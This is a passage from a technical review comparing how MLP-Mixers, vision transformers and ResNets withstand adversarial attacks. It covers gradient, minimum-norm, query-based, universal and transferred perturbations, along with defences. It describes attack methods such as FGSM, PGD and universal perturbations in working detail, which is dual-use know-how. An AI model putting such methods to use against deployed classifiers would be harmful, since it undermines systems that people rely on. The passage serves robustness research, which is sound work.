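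Unlike built-in tolerance, learned tolerance can be lost in further training. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) found that, of the many convolutional architectures it tested, only DenseNet-121 was invariant by design. The others could learn invariance, for example by pre-training on ImageNet, but could lose it when trained further. A Mixer has even less built-in tolerance, so fine-tuning it on a small set of centred images might bring back the sensitivity that Gunasekar saw without augmentation. No study appears to have tested this. Nor does any study appear to have trained a Mixer on ImageNet subsets of increasing size with and without crops, which would show how much data it needs to match a convolutional network under translation.

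## Adversarial perturbations made for one image

An adversarial attack searches for the imperceptible change to a particular picture that most harms a network's prediction, whereas Gunasekar moved test pictures through a fixed list of positions. Mixers withstand the mildest adversarial attacks better than ordinary ResNets do, but every network trained in the standard way fails once the attacker can change each colour value by one brightness level.

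### How the attacks work

An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute how its loss L, which is low when the network favours the correct class y, responds to each input value. The attack looks for a perturbation δ that raises the loss as much as possible while changing no value by more than a budget ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Researchers usually scale images to the range from 0 to 1 and write the budget as a fraction of 255, because an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour. A budget of 1/255 equals one step between levels.

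The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. These tiny changes matter because there are so many that they add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a 224-pixel colour image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 0.3/255 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by about 1.8. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.005.

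Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original picture becomes a poor guide after a large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips the result back into the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

AutoAttack is a stronger standard test that combines two variants of PGD with two attacks of other kinds and needs no tuning.

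Minimum-norm attacks, such as C&W (Carlini and Wagner) and DeepFool, have no fixed perturbation budget. They search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, usually measured by its Euclidean (ℓ₂) norm. A larger perturbation suggests a more robust network. But these attacks aren't guaranteed to find the smallest one, so each reported norm is only an upper bound on the minimum.

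Query-based attacks don't need the network's weights, only its outputs for altered pictures. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Bandits estimates the gradient from the outputs, using earlier estimates and the similarity of neighbouring pixels to reduce the number of queries.

### Gradient attacks on ten checkpoints

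Benz and colleagues ran PGD with 20 steps on their ten checkpoints, using the images from the 2017 competition. Because their success rate includes pictures that a network already got wrong, it also penalises ordinary mistakes. To correct for this, subtract the error rate before the attack and divide by the accuracy before the attack:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{success rate} - \text{clean error}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

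At a budget of 0.1/255, the attack fools Mixer-L/16 less often than ResNet-50 when only pictures that each network classified correctly beforehand are counted. The corrected rates are (41.1 − 20.0)/80.0 = 26% for Mixer-L/16 and (35.8 − 7.0)/93.0 = 31% for ResNet-50. The raw rate is higher for Mixer-L/16 (41.1% against 35.8%) because it already misclassifies 20.0% of these pictures before the attack, while ResNet-50 misclassifies only 7.0%. The corrected columns below are calculated from the published figures and assume that a picture the network got wrong before the attack stays wrong. If the attack fixed some of these, the true rates would be slightly higher.

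| Checkpoint | Accuracy before attack (%) | Success at 0.1/255 (%) | Corrected (%) | Success at 0.3/255 (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 18 | 63.4 | 58 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.0 | 41.1 | 26 | 67.3 | 59 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.6 | 29.2 | 17 | 68.3 | 63 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 44.9 | 30 | 77.0 | 71 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet-21K) | 90.7 | 22.6 | 15 | 63.6 | 60 |
| ViT-L/16 (ImageNet-21K) | 89.3 | 22.8 | 14 | 60.1 | 55 |
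| ResNet-18 | 83.7 | 46.1 | 36 | 90.0 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0 | 35.8 | 31 | 86.3 | 85 |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | 90.4 | 47.9 | 42 | 93.7 | 93 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 96.3 | 39.4 | 37 | 90.2 | 90 |

At a perturbation size of 0.3/255, all four ResNets lose at least 85% of their correct answers, while the Mixers and vision transformers lose 55% to 71%. Among the models with matched ImageNet accuracy, Mixer-B/16 loses 58%, ViT-B/16 63% and ResNet-50 85%. The Mixer is therefore about as robust as the transformer here, and clearly more robust than the ResNet.

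The advantage almost disappears at 1/255, where the raw rates run from 92.1% for Mixer-L/16 to 99.9% for ResNet-18. The architectures differ mainly at smaller budgets such as 0.3/255, which is less than half a brightness level. Rounding would remove a perturbation that small if the attacker had to save the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file.

The comparison also depends on the attack. At 3/255, FGSM succeeds on 78.0% of pictures for Mixer-B/16, and PGD succeeds on all of them. The gap is much smaller for ResNet-50, where FGSM succeeds on 93.9% and PGD on 100%. A single large step seems to work worse on Mixers and transformers, so an evaluation using only FGSM would overstate their robustness.

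The minimum-norm attacks give a less clear ranking.

| Checkpoint | C&W, mean ℓ₂ length | DeepFool, mean ℓ₂ length |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 0.375 | 0.339 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 0.297 | 0.377 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.408 | 0.308 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet-21K) | 0.468 | 0.425 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.302 | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.371 | 0.287 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 0.380 | 0.149 |

For scale, a perturbation that changed all 150,528 values by 0.3/255 would have a length of 0.46. Under C&W, Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 are practically equal. But DeepFool found shorter perturbations for most of the models, and for the SWSL ResNet-50 they were less than half as long. C&W evidently did not find the shortest perturbations, so the smaller of the two values is the better estimate for each model. By that estimate, Mixer-B/16 (0.339) is modestly more robust than the matched ViT-B/16 (0.308) and ResNet-50 (0.287).

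Benz and colleagues also measured robustness for each class of the ImageNet validation set, using PGD at 0.3/255. Robustness varied widely between classes. ViT-L/16, for example, kept all its accuracy on the orchid "yellow lady's slipper" and none on "screen". The Mixers and transformers were more robust than the ResNets in over 945 of the 1,000 classes, so a few easy classes do not explain their advantage. This test also avoids the uneven starting accuracies of the competition images.

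The team then compared the models' accuracies on the 1,000 classes by cosine similarity. Mixers and transformers resembled each other, and so did the two ResNets. This is weaker evidence of shared behaviour than it seems, because cosine similarity also depends on overall accuracy. Two models that score (40%, 30%) and (30%, 40%) on two classes have a similarity of 0.96, while two that score (15%, 5%) and (5%, 15%) have a similarity of 0.60, although both pairs differ by ten points per class. Mixers and transformers keep more accuracy under attack, so their similarity would tend to be higher even if they failed on different classes.

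### Query-based attacks

Benz and colleagues ran the two query-based attacks on 100 random images. The Boundary Attack needed perturbations with a mean length of 1.97 for Mixer-B/16, 1.95 for Mixer-L/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50, compared with 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 7.41 for ViT-L/16. By this test, the Mixers are close to the ResNets in robustness and much less robust than the transformers. These perturbations are several times longer than those from the gradient attacks, so their length reflects how hard a network is to search more than how close its nearest error lies.

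Bandits, with a limit of 10,000 queries and a maximum length of 5, produced one striking figure.

| Checkpoint | Success rate (%) | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 41 | 1,748 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 87 | 1,697 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91 | 1,307 |
| ViT-L/16 | 81 | 2,558 |
| ResNet-18 | 98 | 861 |
| ResNet-50 | 94 | 743 |

A success rate of 41% would make Mixer-B/16 by far the most robust model in the study, but the Boundary Attack's results contradict this. Since the mean perturbation length is 1.97, at most 39% of the pictures can need a length of 5 or more. A perturbation within the limit therefore exists for at least 61% of the pictures (assuming the two samples of 100 are alike), and Bandits failed to find many of them. Bandits' low success rate is a failure of the attack on this checkpoint, and nothing in Mixer-L/16's results suggests that it is a property of Mixers.

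### Shift invariance as a possible cause

One explanation for the weakness of convolutional networks is that shift invariance itself reduces adversarial robustness. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove this for linear classifiers in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. Their simplest case has two training images, a white dot and a black dot, each on a grey background.

With four pixels, and grey as 0, the images are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0). They lie a distance of 2 apart, so an unrestricted classifier can put its boundary halfway, and an attacker needs a perturbation of length 1 to cross it. Now require the classifier to give the same answer for every circular shift of an image. If its weights **w** separate all shifts of one image from all shifts of the other, they must also separate the averages over those shifts, and the average of **w** · **x** over all shifts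 is

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

where d is the number of pixels. Only the sum of the pixels is left to tell the images apart. An attacker can now subtract 0.25 from every pixel of the white-dot image, which gives (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The sum is zero, so the image lies on the boundary, and the perturbation has a length of only 0.5. In general the length is 1/√d, which for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is about 0.0045. The altered picture still looks like a white dot.

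Neural networks are not linear, but Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with averaging at the end learns this same boundary from the two images. An infinitely wide fully connected network learns the unrestricted one. In their experiments, finite networks trained on the task behaved the same way.

They trained one convolutional layer on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and varied only the amount of circular padding. With no padding, the network is fully connected, and it gave a digit and its shifted copy the same label 18% of the time. With full padding, this rose to 98%. The more shift-invariant versions were less robust to PGD. They also compared pretrained models on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 gave two shifts of a picture the same label 83.5% of the time, compared with 87.2% for a similar ResNet-50, and the transformer was much more robust. The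 MNIST experiment is the better evidence because the ImageNet models differ in many other ways, and their four-point gap in consistency is small compared with their gap in robustness.

Invariance does not always reduce robustness. Singla and colleagues also built a dataset from sine and cosine waves, in which each shifted example is a combination of two waves already in the class. The convolutional network was more robust on this dataset, with a mean distance to an adversarial example of 0.272, against 0.129 for the fully connected network. On a dataset of random vectors, whose shifts point in many new directions, the fully connected network was more robust (0.113 against 0.033). They tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies bring the classes closer together.

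Benz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a similar toy task that also has one image per class. Each image is 224 pixels wide and has a black stripe through the centre of a grey background, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They trained three small networks of under 5 million weights and measured the length of the perturbation that changed each network's answer.

| Network | C&W, ℓ₂ length | DDN, ℓ₂ length |
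|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| Vision transformer | 27.82 | 59.99 |

DDN is another minimum-norm attack. Fooling the convolutional network took the smallest perturbations. These were stripes repeated across the whole picture, because the network responds to a stripe wherever it lies. The fully connected network responds only to a stripe in the centre, and its perturbation was mainly a single central stripe. The transformer's perturbation consisted of square patches. Benz and colleagues call the link between invariance and vulnerability "vague" and point out that little can be concluded about robustness from two pictures. The two attacks' results for the transformer also differ by a factor of two. The task did not include a Mixer.

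Singla and colleagues note that building invariance into a network resembles training a fully connected network on all shifted copies of its data. A Mixer trained with random crops should therefore also lose some robustness. Pretrained Mixers have about the same translation error as convolutional networks of equal accuracy, so the two should be about equally vulnerable if this explanation holds, but at 0.3/255 they are not. The findings are still compatible if vulnerability depends on invariance to large circular shifts, which the theorem assumes and the local equivariance error doesn't measure. Training the same Mixer with several crop sizes, as Gunasekar did with ResMLP, and attacking each version would test this directly.

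### Are Mixers really more robust?

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked many released checkpoints, including a Mixer-B/16 trained only on ImageNet. They report accuracy after the attack on 1,000 images, so higher figures are better. Their smallest perturbation budget, 0.001, is about 0.26/255.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy before attack (%) | After 40-step PGD (%) | After AutoAttack (%) |
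|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 41.9 | 34.5 |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 76.7 | 63.4 | 59.8 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d variant) | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 24.9 | 14.3 |

The Mixer is still more robust than the ResNets under the stronger attack. Under PGD it looks no better than ConvNeXt-S, but AutoAttack lowers ConvNeXt-S's accuracy by 26 points and the Mixer's by only 7. Another of their tables, which should repeat the PGD results, gives the Mixer 34.5%, probably a copying error, since that is its AutoAttack figure. Under AutoAttack, the Mixer's accuracy is 3.8% at a budget of 0.003 and zero at 0.005, or 1.3/255. That agrees with the near-total failure Benz and colleagues saw at 1/255.

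Shao and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are more robust than both Mixers and convolutional networks, and they attribute this to a weaker reliance on fine detail. Their own figures make it hard to credit any architecture for the robustness. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16 are the same network with different training, and the three versions in the table classify 20%, 40% and 60% of images correctly after AutoAttack. The Mixer, at 34.5%, falls within that range, and the 21-point gap between it and the ResNet-50 variant is smaller than the 40-point spread among the three versions. Self-attention cannot be the main cause either, because Swin-S uses it and does worse than ResNet-18.

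The Mixers in these studies also trained with RandAugment and mixup, which the usual ResNet recipe lacks. Bai and colleagues added these two augmentations to ResNet-50 and raised its accuracy under their texture-patch attack from 19.7% to 31.7%. A patch attack differs from a gradient attack with a small perturbation budget, so the gain may not carry over, but it shows that the Mixer training recipe can itself affect robustness.

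When Bai and colleagues matched ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on size, accuracy and number of training passes, the gap under AutoAttack narrowed, with scores of 17.8% and 22.1% respectively at a budget of 0.001. At 4/255 both networks scored zero. Pinto and colleagues object that this design shortens the transformer's training and removes some of its regularisation, so DeiT performs well below its best. They prefer to keep each model's own training recipe, as Shao and colleagues did. That approach suits someone choosing among released models, but it can't isolate the effect of token mixing.

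A network that survives one attack may still fail against a better one, so Shao and colleagues also computed guarantees with randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no perturbation below a certain length can change the result. At a length of 0.5, ViT-S/16 had a correct and guaranteed answer for 39.7% of pictures, ConvNeXt-S for 34.8% and ResNet-50 for 26.8%. Shao and colleagues give no guarantees for a Mixer.

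### Adversarial training

All the networks so far saw only ordinary pictures in training. Adversarial training attacks each training picture first and then teaches the network to classify the result:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights. Bai and colleagues used adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, at which their normally trained networks had scored zero. DeiT-S then kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 26.4%, while both lost about ten points of ordinary accuracy. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU, which transformers use, raised its accuracy under attack to 35.5%, matching DeiT-S. This is probably because ReLU's abrupt change of slope gives the training attack poor gradients.

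Mixers already use GELU, so they should not have this handicap. But none of these studies adversarially trained a Mixer, and doing so may be difficult. A Mixer overfits more than a vision transformer, so it needs strong augmentation, and strong augmentation made the adversarial training of DeiT-S fail at first, leaving the model with about 4% accuracy under attack.

SAM, which applies the same worst-case idea to the weights, might improve robustness with less computation. The SAM-trained transformer is the most robust model in the table above. Chen and colleagues' SAM-trained Mixer-B/16 would be the obvious model to attack next.

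### A defence at test time

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that changes how a network processes a test image without changing its weights. The method shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction, runs each copy through the network, shifts the resulting feature maps back, and averages them. With d = 3 there are 7 × 7 = 49 copies.

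The idea is that an attacker tunes the perturbation to one exact alignment of picture and network. Even a one-pixel shift changes what a Mixer's patch embedding computes, so the perturbation loses much of its effect while the object remains recognisable. The errors in the 49 copies are correlated, so averaging shrinks them less than it would if they were unrelated. In a small vision transformer, Lao and colleagues measured an average correlation between the errors of 0.09 at the patch embedding and 0.36 in the last layer. With a correlation of 0.36, averaging 49 equally large errors leaves about 61% of their original size, compared with 14% (1/√49) for unrelated errors.

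The Mixer test used ImageNet weights, a new linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and features averaged just before that classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | No attack | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.13 | 31.41 | 21.76 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Defence, d = 1 | 89.99 | 71.68 | 71.55 | 58.19 | 49.87 |
| Defence, d = 3 | 89.92 | 74.05 | 74.08 | 73.32 | 65.38 |

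The rise from 0.03% to 65.38% would be remarkable if the attacker had known about the defence, but Lao and colleagues report no such adaptive attack on the Mixer. They do report one, which uses the gradients of all the copies, on a ResNet-18 that had already gone through adversarial training. Under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, that network's accuracy was 46.4% without the defence, 55.2% with it, and 52.4% when the attack took the defence into account, so about two thirds of the gain remained.

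The Mixer's results suggest that the attack was not designed for the defence. With d = 3, accuracy under FGSM is the same at 2/255 as at 8/255, although an attack aimed at the defended network should lower accuracy further when the perturbation limit is four times as large. It is also hard to believe that a Mixer without adversarial training could reach 65% against an attacker who knew about the defence, when the adversarially trained ResNet-18 reaches 52% with the same defence.

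Lao and colleagues count the memory use of an adaptive attack as part of the protection, since the attack raises it from 346 MB to 10.6 GB for one 224-pixel picture. But a single large graphics card has that much memory, and an attacker could also compute the gradients one copy at a time. Until someone runs the adaptive attack on a Mixer, the 65% measures protection only against attackers who don't know about the defence.

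## Perturbations that work across images and across architectures

Gradient attacks fit a perturbation to one picture and one network, so a less specific perturbation would save an attacker a lot of work. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on most of the pictures to which the attacker adds it. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) defines a perturbation as transferring if more than one network misclassifies the perturbed picture. Mixers behave much like other networks under transferred perturbations but appear to fail almost completely under universal ones, though the second finding comes from a single experiment with some odd features.

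### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation v solves nearly the same problem as an ordinary attack, except that it has to work on average over many pictures x with correct classes y:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \Pr_{x}\big[f(x+v) \neq y\big]$$

Benz and colleagues computed one such pattern for each of eight checkpoints, with a budget of 10/255, and tested every pattern on all eight. They used the competition images, which an earlier version of the study, *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, describes as 1,000 pictures from 430 classes. Both vision transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network misclassified.

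| Target | No perturbation | Its own pattern | Patterns from its own family | Patterns from other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.3 | 93.9 | 42.1 | 11.8–16.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 10.7 | 84.8 | 32.7 | 11.6–14.9 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 13.8 | 98.6 | 96.3 | 95.3–95.7 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 20.0 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 95.6–96.0 |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | 9.6 | 91.2 | 50.4–66.2 | 30.3–43.3 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 3.7 | 87.1 | 46.1–57.0 | 15.5–29.2 |
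| ResNet-18 | 16.3 | 93.7 | 46.8–63.4 | 38.7–46.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 91.9 | 46.6–63.3 | 26.0–37.2 |

Every network misclassifies most pictures when the attacker uses a pattern made for that network. Patterns made for Mixers and ResNets barely affect the transformers. ViT-L/16 misclassifies 10.7% of the original pictures and 12.0% of those with ResNet-50's pattern. The ResNets lose more accuracy, especially to patterns from other ResNets. The Mixers misclassify more than 95% of the pictures whichever network the pattern came from. Benz and colleagues call the Mixers "extremely vulnerable" to universal perturbations and say they have no clear explanation for this.

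### Is the weakness real?

The Mixers' error rates are suspiciously constant. Patterns from the six transformers and ResNets, each tested on both Mixers, gave twelve error rates, all between 95.3% and 96.0%. The Mixers therefore classified between 40 and 47 of the 1,000 pictures correctly each time, a spread that sampling error alone could produce. Other networks' error rates depend heavily on which network the pattern came from. ResNet-50's, for example, ranges from 26.0% with Mixer-L/16's pattern to 63.3% with ResNet-18's.

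The result is also hard to reconcile with the same team's transfer experiment. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 separately for each picture, with a larger budget of 16/255, made Mixer-B/16 misclassify only 28.4% of pictures, whereas ResNet-50's universal pattern, at 10/255, made it misclassify 95.4%. On every target outside the Mixer family, the universal pattern did less damage than the picture-specific perturbations, as expected from a smaller and less specific attack.

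One explanation is that these two checkpoints are sensitive to almost any strong pattern that stays the same from image to image. Another is that the experiment prepared the Mixers' inputs incorrectly, for example with the wrong normalisation (the rescaling of pixel values before they enter a network). If the Mixers' error was already about 95% before any pattern was added, patterns made from other models would leave it there and their own would raise it slightly, which matches the table. But both checkpoints had normal accuracy in the team's other experiments, so the mistake would have to be confined to this one. The Mixers' patterns also raised ResNet-18's error from 16.3% to about 40%, nearly as much as the transformers' patterns did, so the gradients used to make them were probably not meaningless. However, plain noise of the same size might also raise ResNet-18's error that much, and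 the experiment had no noise control.

Other evidence suggests that Mixers are probably not weak to noise in general. Benz and colleagues found Mixer-B/16 more accurate than ResNet-50 on photographs with common corruptions, including random noise. *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports a method that almost doubled the success rate of perturbations made on a transformer, ConViT-B, at fooling Mixer-B. Success can't exceed 100%, so the older methods, whose perturbations were not universal, must have fooled Mixer-B on at most about half the pictures.

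Fine detail in the patterns doesn't explain the result either. Shao and colleagues split PGD perturbations into coarse and fine components and added each separately to the images. At a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), Mixer-B/16's accuracy was 60.0% with the coarse component and 6.7% with the fine one. The figures for ResNet-50 (the 32x4d variant) were 59.0% and 3.3%. It is about as weak against fine perturbations as the Mixer, yet ResNets don't collapse under universal patterns made on other models. Benz and colleagues observed that ViT-L/16's universal pattern was the smoothest of all, but it still caused a 95.6% error rate on both Mixers.

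A few simple controls would settle the matter. Running the Mixers through the same code with no perturbation should give errors of 13.8% and 20.0%. Random noise of 10/255 would show whether the pattern matters. If independent noise for each pixel is harmless but a random 16-pixel tile repeated across the picture is not, the weakness lies in how the network handles repeated structure. If patterns from very different sources all push pictures into the same few wrong classes, the checkpoint is easy to push in some direction. Both Mixers were trained on the same data with the same kind of recipe, so the test also needs a different checkpoint, such as the version pre-trained on ImageNet-21K or the one trained with SAM.

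So far the 95% figure comes from two checkpoints in one experiment, and two other studies that attacked Mixers don't show whether it holds more widely. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites the finding without repeating the test. For *Robust ART* (2021), Tang, Gong and colleagues trained their own Mixers and ran nine attacks on them, none of them universal. *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) found ConvMixer weak against transferred perturbations, but ConvMixer mixes its patches with convolutions, so this result doesn't test the MLP-Mixer.

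### Fixed mixing weights as a possible cause

If the weakness is real, the fixed token-mixing weights could be responsible. In both Mixers and vision transformers, the patch embedding is linear, so a universal perturbation adds the same vector to a given token in every image. The two differ in the next step, token mixing, where only the Mixer's weights are the same for every image.

In the earlier example of a picture with four patches, a hidden token-mixing unit might have the weights (1, 1, −1, −1). A perturbation that changes one channel by (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) then raises the unit's input by 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, whatever the picture contains, though LayerNorm makes this approximate. A pattern that pushes the unit the wrong way for one picture therefore does so for every picture. The same weights process all 768 channels, so one spatial layout can disturb many features at once.

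In a transformer, the effect of a perturbation depends on the image. If a token attends to the patches with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the same perturbation shifts its weighted average by 0.30. In another image, where the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, it shifts the average by −0.30. The perturbation also changes the attention weights, which makes its effect even harder to keep constant.

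This is only a hypothesis, and the table gives reasons to doubt it. A ResNet's filters are also the same for every picture, but ResNets do not collapse under patterns computed on other families. Attention offers little protection against patterns computed on the same network, since ViT-B/16 fails on 93.9% of pictures and ResNet-50 on 91.9%. The hypothesis could explain why a pattern computed on a Mixer works on that Mixer for most pictures, but not why a pattern computed on a ResNet-18, without any knowledge of the Mixer's weights, works almost as well. Running the universal test on ResMLP, which also has fixed token-mixing weights, would be a good check.

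### Transfer between architectures

According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Szegedy and colleagues first examined the transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks in 2014, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a year later that it happens because perturbations align closely with a model's weights. If two networks learn similar weights, a perturbation that aligns with one will also align with the other.

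Benz and colleagues computed a perturbation for each image with seven gradient steps and a budget of 16/255, then tested the perturbed images on the other checkpoints. The table gives the percentage misclassified and, in brackets, the rate corrected for clean errors as in the white-box results.

| Source | Target ViT-B/16 | Target Mixer-B/16 | Target ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 100 | 48.8 (41) | 31.7 (27) |
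| ViT-L/16 | 90.9 (90) | 45.7 (37) | 30.9 (26) |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9 (27) | 100 | 32.0 (27) |
| Mixer-L/16 | 27.7 (20) | 80.3 (77) | 28.4 (23) |
| ResNet-18 | 18.2 (10) | 28.9 (18) | 81.6 (80) |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7 (9) | 28.4 (17) | 100 |

Transfer is high within a family, between 77% and 90% after subtracting clean errors, and much lower between families. Transformers' perturbations affect Mixer-B/16 more than they affect ResNet-50, which suggests that Mixers are more like transformers than ResNets are. But Mixer-B/16's perturbations affect ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 equally, at 27%. ResNet-50's perturbations also fool Mixer-B/16 more often than they fool ViT-B/16 (17% against 9%), which may just mean that the Mixer is more fragile. Transfer rates depend on both the similarity of the two networks and the general fragility of the target, and subtracting clean errors only partly corrects for fragility.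 Comparing each rate with the damage from random noise of the same size would help.

High transfer within a family could come from shared training rather than shared architecture, because the two Mixers share a training recipe and the two transformers share their pre-training data. Benz and colleagues' ResNets can be used to check this. Perturbations from the SWSL ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50, which has the same architecture but different training data, on 51.0% of pictures (47% after correction). Perturbations from ResNet-18, a smaller network with the same training data as the ordinary ResNet-50, fooled it on 81.6%.

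Lyu and colleagues call their study the first on the transferability of Mixer perturbations, though Benz and colleagues had already reported results on it. Lyu's group avoided the clean-error problem by using 1,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly. The table gives success rates for standard PGD with a budget of 16/255 and 50 steps. Mixer-Glu is a Mixer with a gated MLP.

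| Source | ResMLP-36 | SwinMLP-B | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 18.5 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixer-Glu | 30.9 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 10.1 |

Mixer-B/16's perturbations work best on ResMLP-36, whose design is closest to its own, but they fool SwinMLP-B, another network without attention, less often than they fool either transformer. Mixer-L/16's perturbations hardly transfer at all. The absolute rates are far below those of Benz and colleagues, who found that Mixer-B/16's perturbations fooled ResNet-50 on 27% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 2.6% here. Pictures that every model gets right are probably easier to classify and harder to disturb. The longer attack may also lower the rates, since Shao and colleagues note that single-step attacks transfer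 better than attacks with many steps. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and only the order within a study is informative.

The search for a perturbation can overfit to the source network, so low transfer doesn't prove that two networks rely on different features. Lyu and colleagues randomly masked part of each Mixer layer's input while they computed the perturbation. This raised the success rate of Mixer-B/16's perturbations on ResMLP-36 from 18.5% to 33.7%, and on ResNet-50 from 2.6% to 14.6%. The networks had not changed, so the original rates understated how much their weaknesses overlap.

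### Which networks resemble each other

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) measures how similar two networks are by how often adversarial examples made for one fool the other. The study attacked 69 ImageNet classifiers, with accuracies between 79% and 83%, using PGD at 8/255, and counted only images that both networks in a pair had classified correctly. The score is the logarithm of the average success rate, in percent, in the two directions, so its maximum is log 100, or about 4.6.

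They then grouped the networks into ten clusters by score. ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S fell into the same cluster as ViT-S and two DeiT models. Networks in this cluster typically have 16-pixel patches, a constant resolution, GELU and LayerNorm. The larger ResMLP-B24 fell into a cluster with Swin-T and the convolutional ConvNeXt-T. The MLP-based networks therefore did not form their own group, and how a network takes in the image seems to matter as well as how it mixes tokens. The 69 networks do not include MLP-Mixer.

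Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture affects similarity more than training does. The average score, which is the logarithm of a success rate, was 2.73 (about 15%) between different architectures, 3.27 (about 26%) between ResNet-50s from different training regimes, and 4.23 (about 69%) between ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights. Changing the training regime alone accounts for most of the drop from 69% to 15%. Some of the models with different architectures were also trained differently, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect of architecture alone must be smaller than these scores suggest.

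Tang and colleagues used more similar training settings across networks. They trained 49 networks for 100 epochs with the same augmentation and measured how well FGSM perturbations of size 8/255 transferred between them. The networks split into ordinary convolutional networks, lightweight convolutional networks, and a group with the vision transformers, DeiTs and Mixers. Perturbations mostly transferred better within a group than between groups. However, the transformers and Mixers were trained with AdamW and the convolutional networks with SGD, so the difference in optimiser nearly matches the grouping. The optimiser is probably not the whole cause, since Swin was also trained with AdamW and did not behave like the other transformers. The Mixers also classified poorly under this recipe, with Mixer-B/16 reaching only 62.6% accuracy.

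Newer work mostly agrees that perturbations from older convolutional networks transfer poorly to other kinds of architecture. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations from ResNet-50 transfer well to DenseNet-121 but very poorly to transformers and MLP-based networks, and attributes this to the limited context that convolutions use. *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* found that perturbations from transformers fooled MLP-based networks much more often than convolutional ones. It attributes this to the feed-forward layers that transformers and MLP-based networks share, which in a Mixer are the channel-mixing step. The two also share the patch embedding, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the feed-forward layers.

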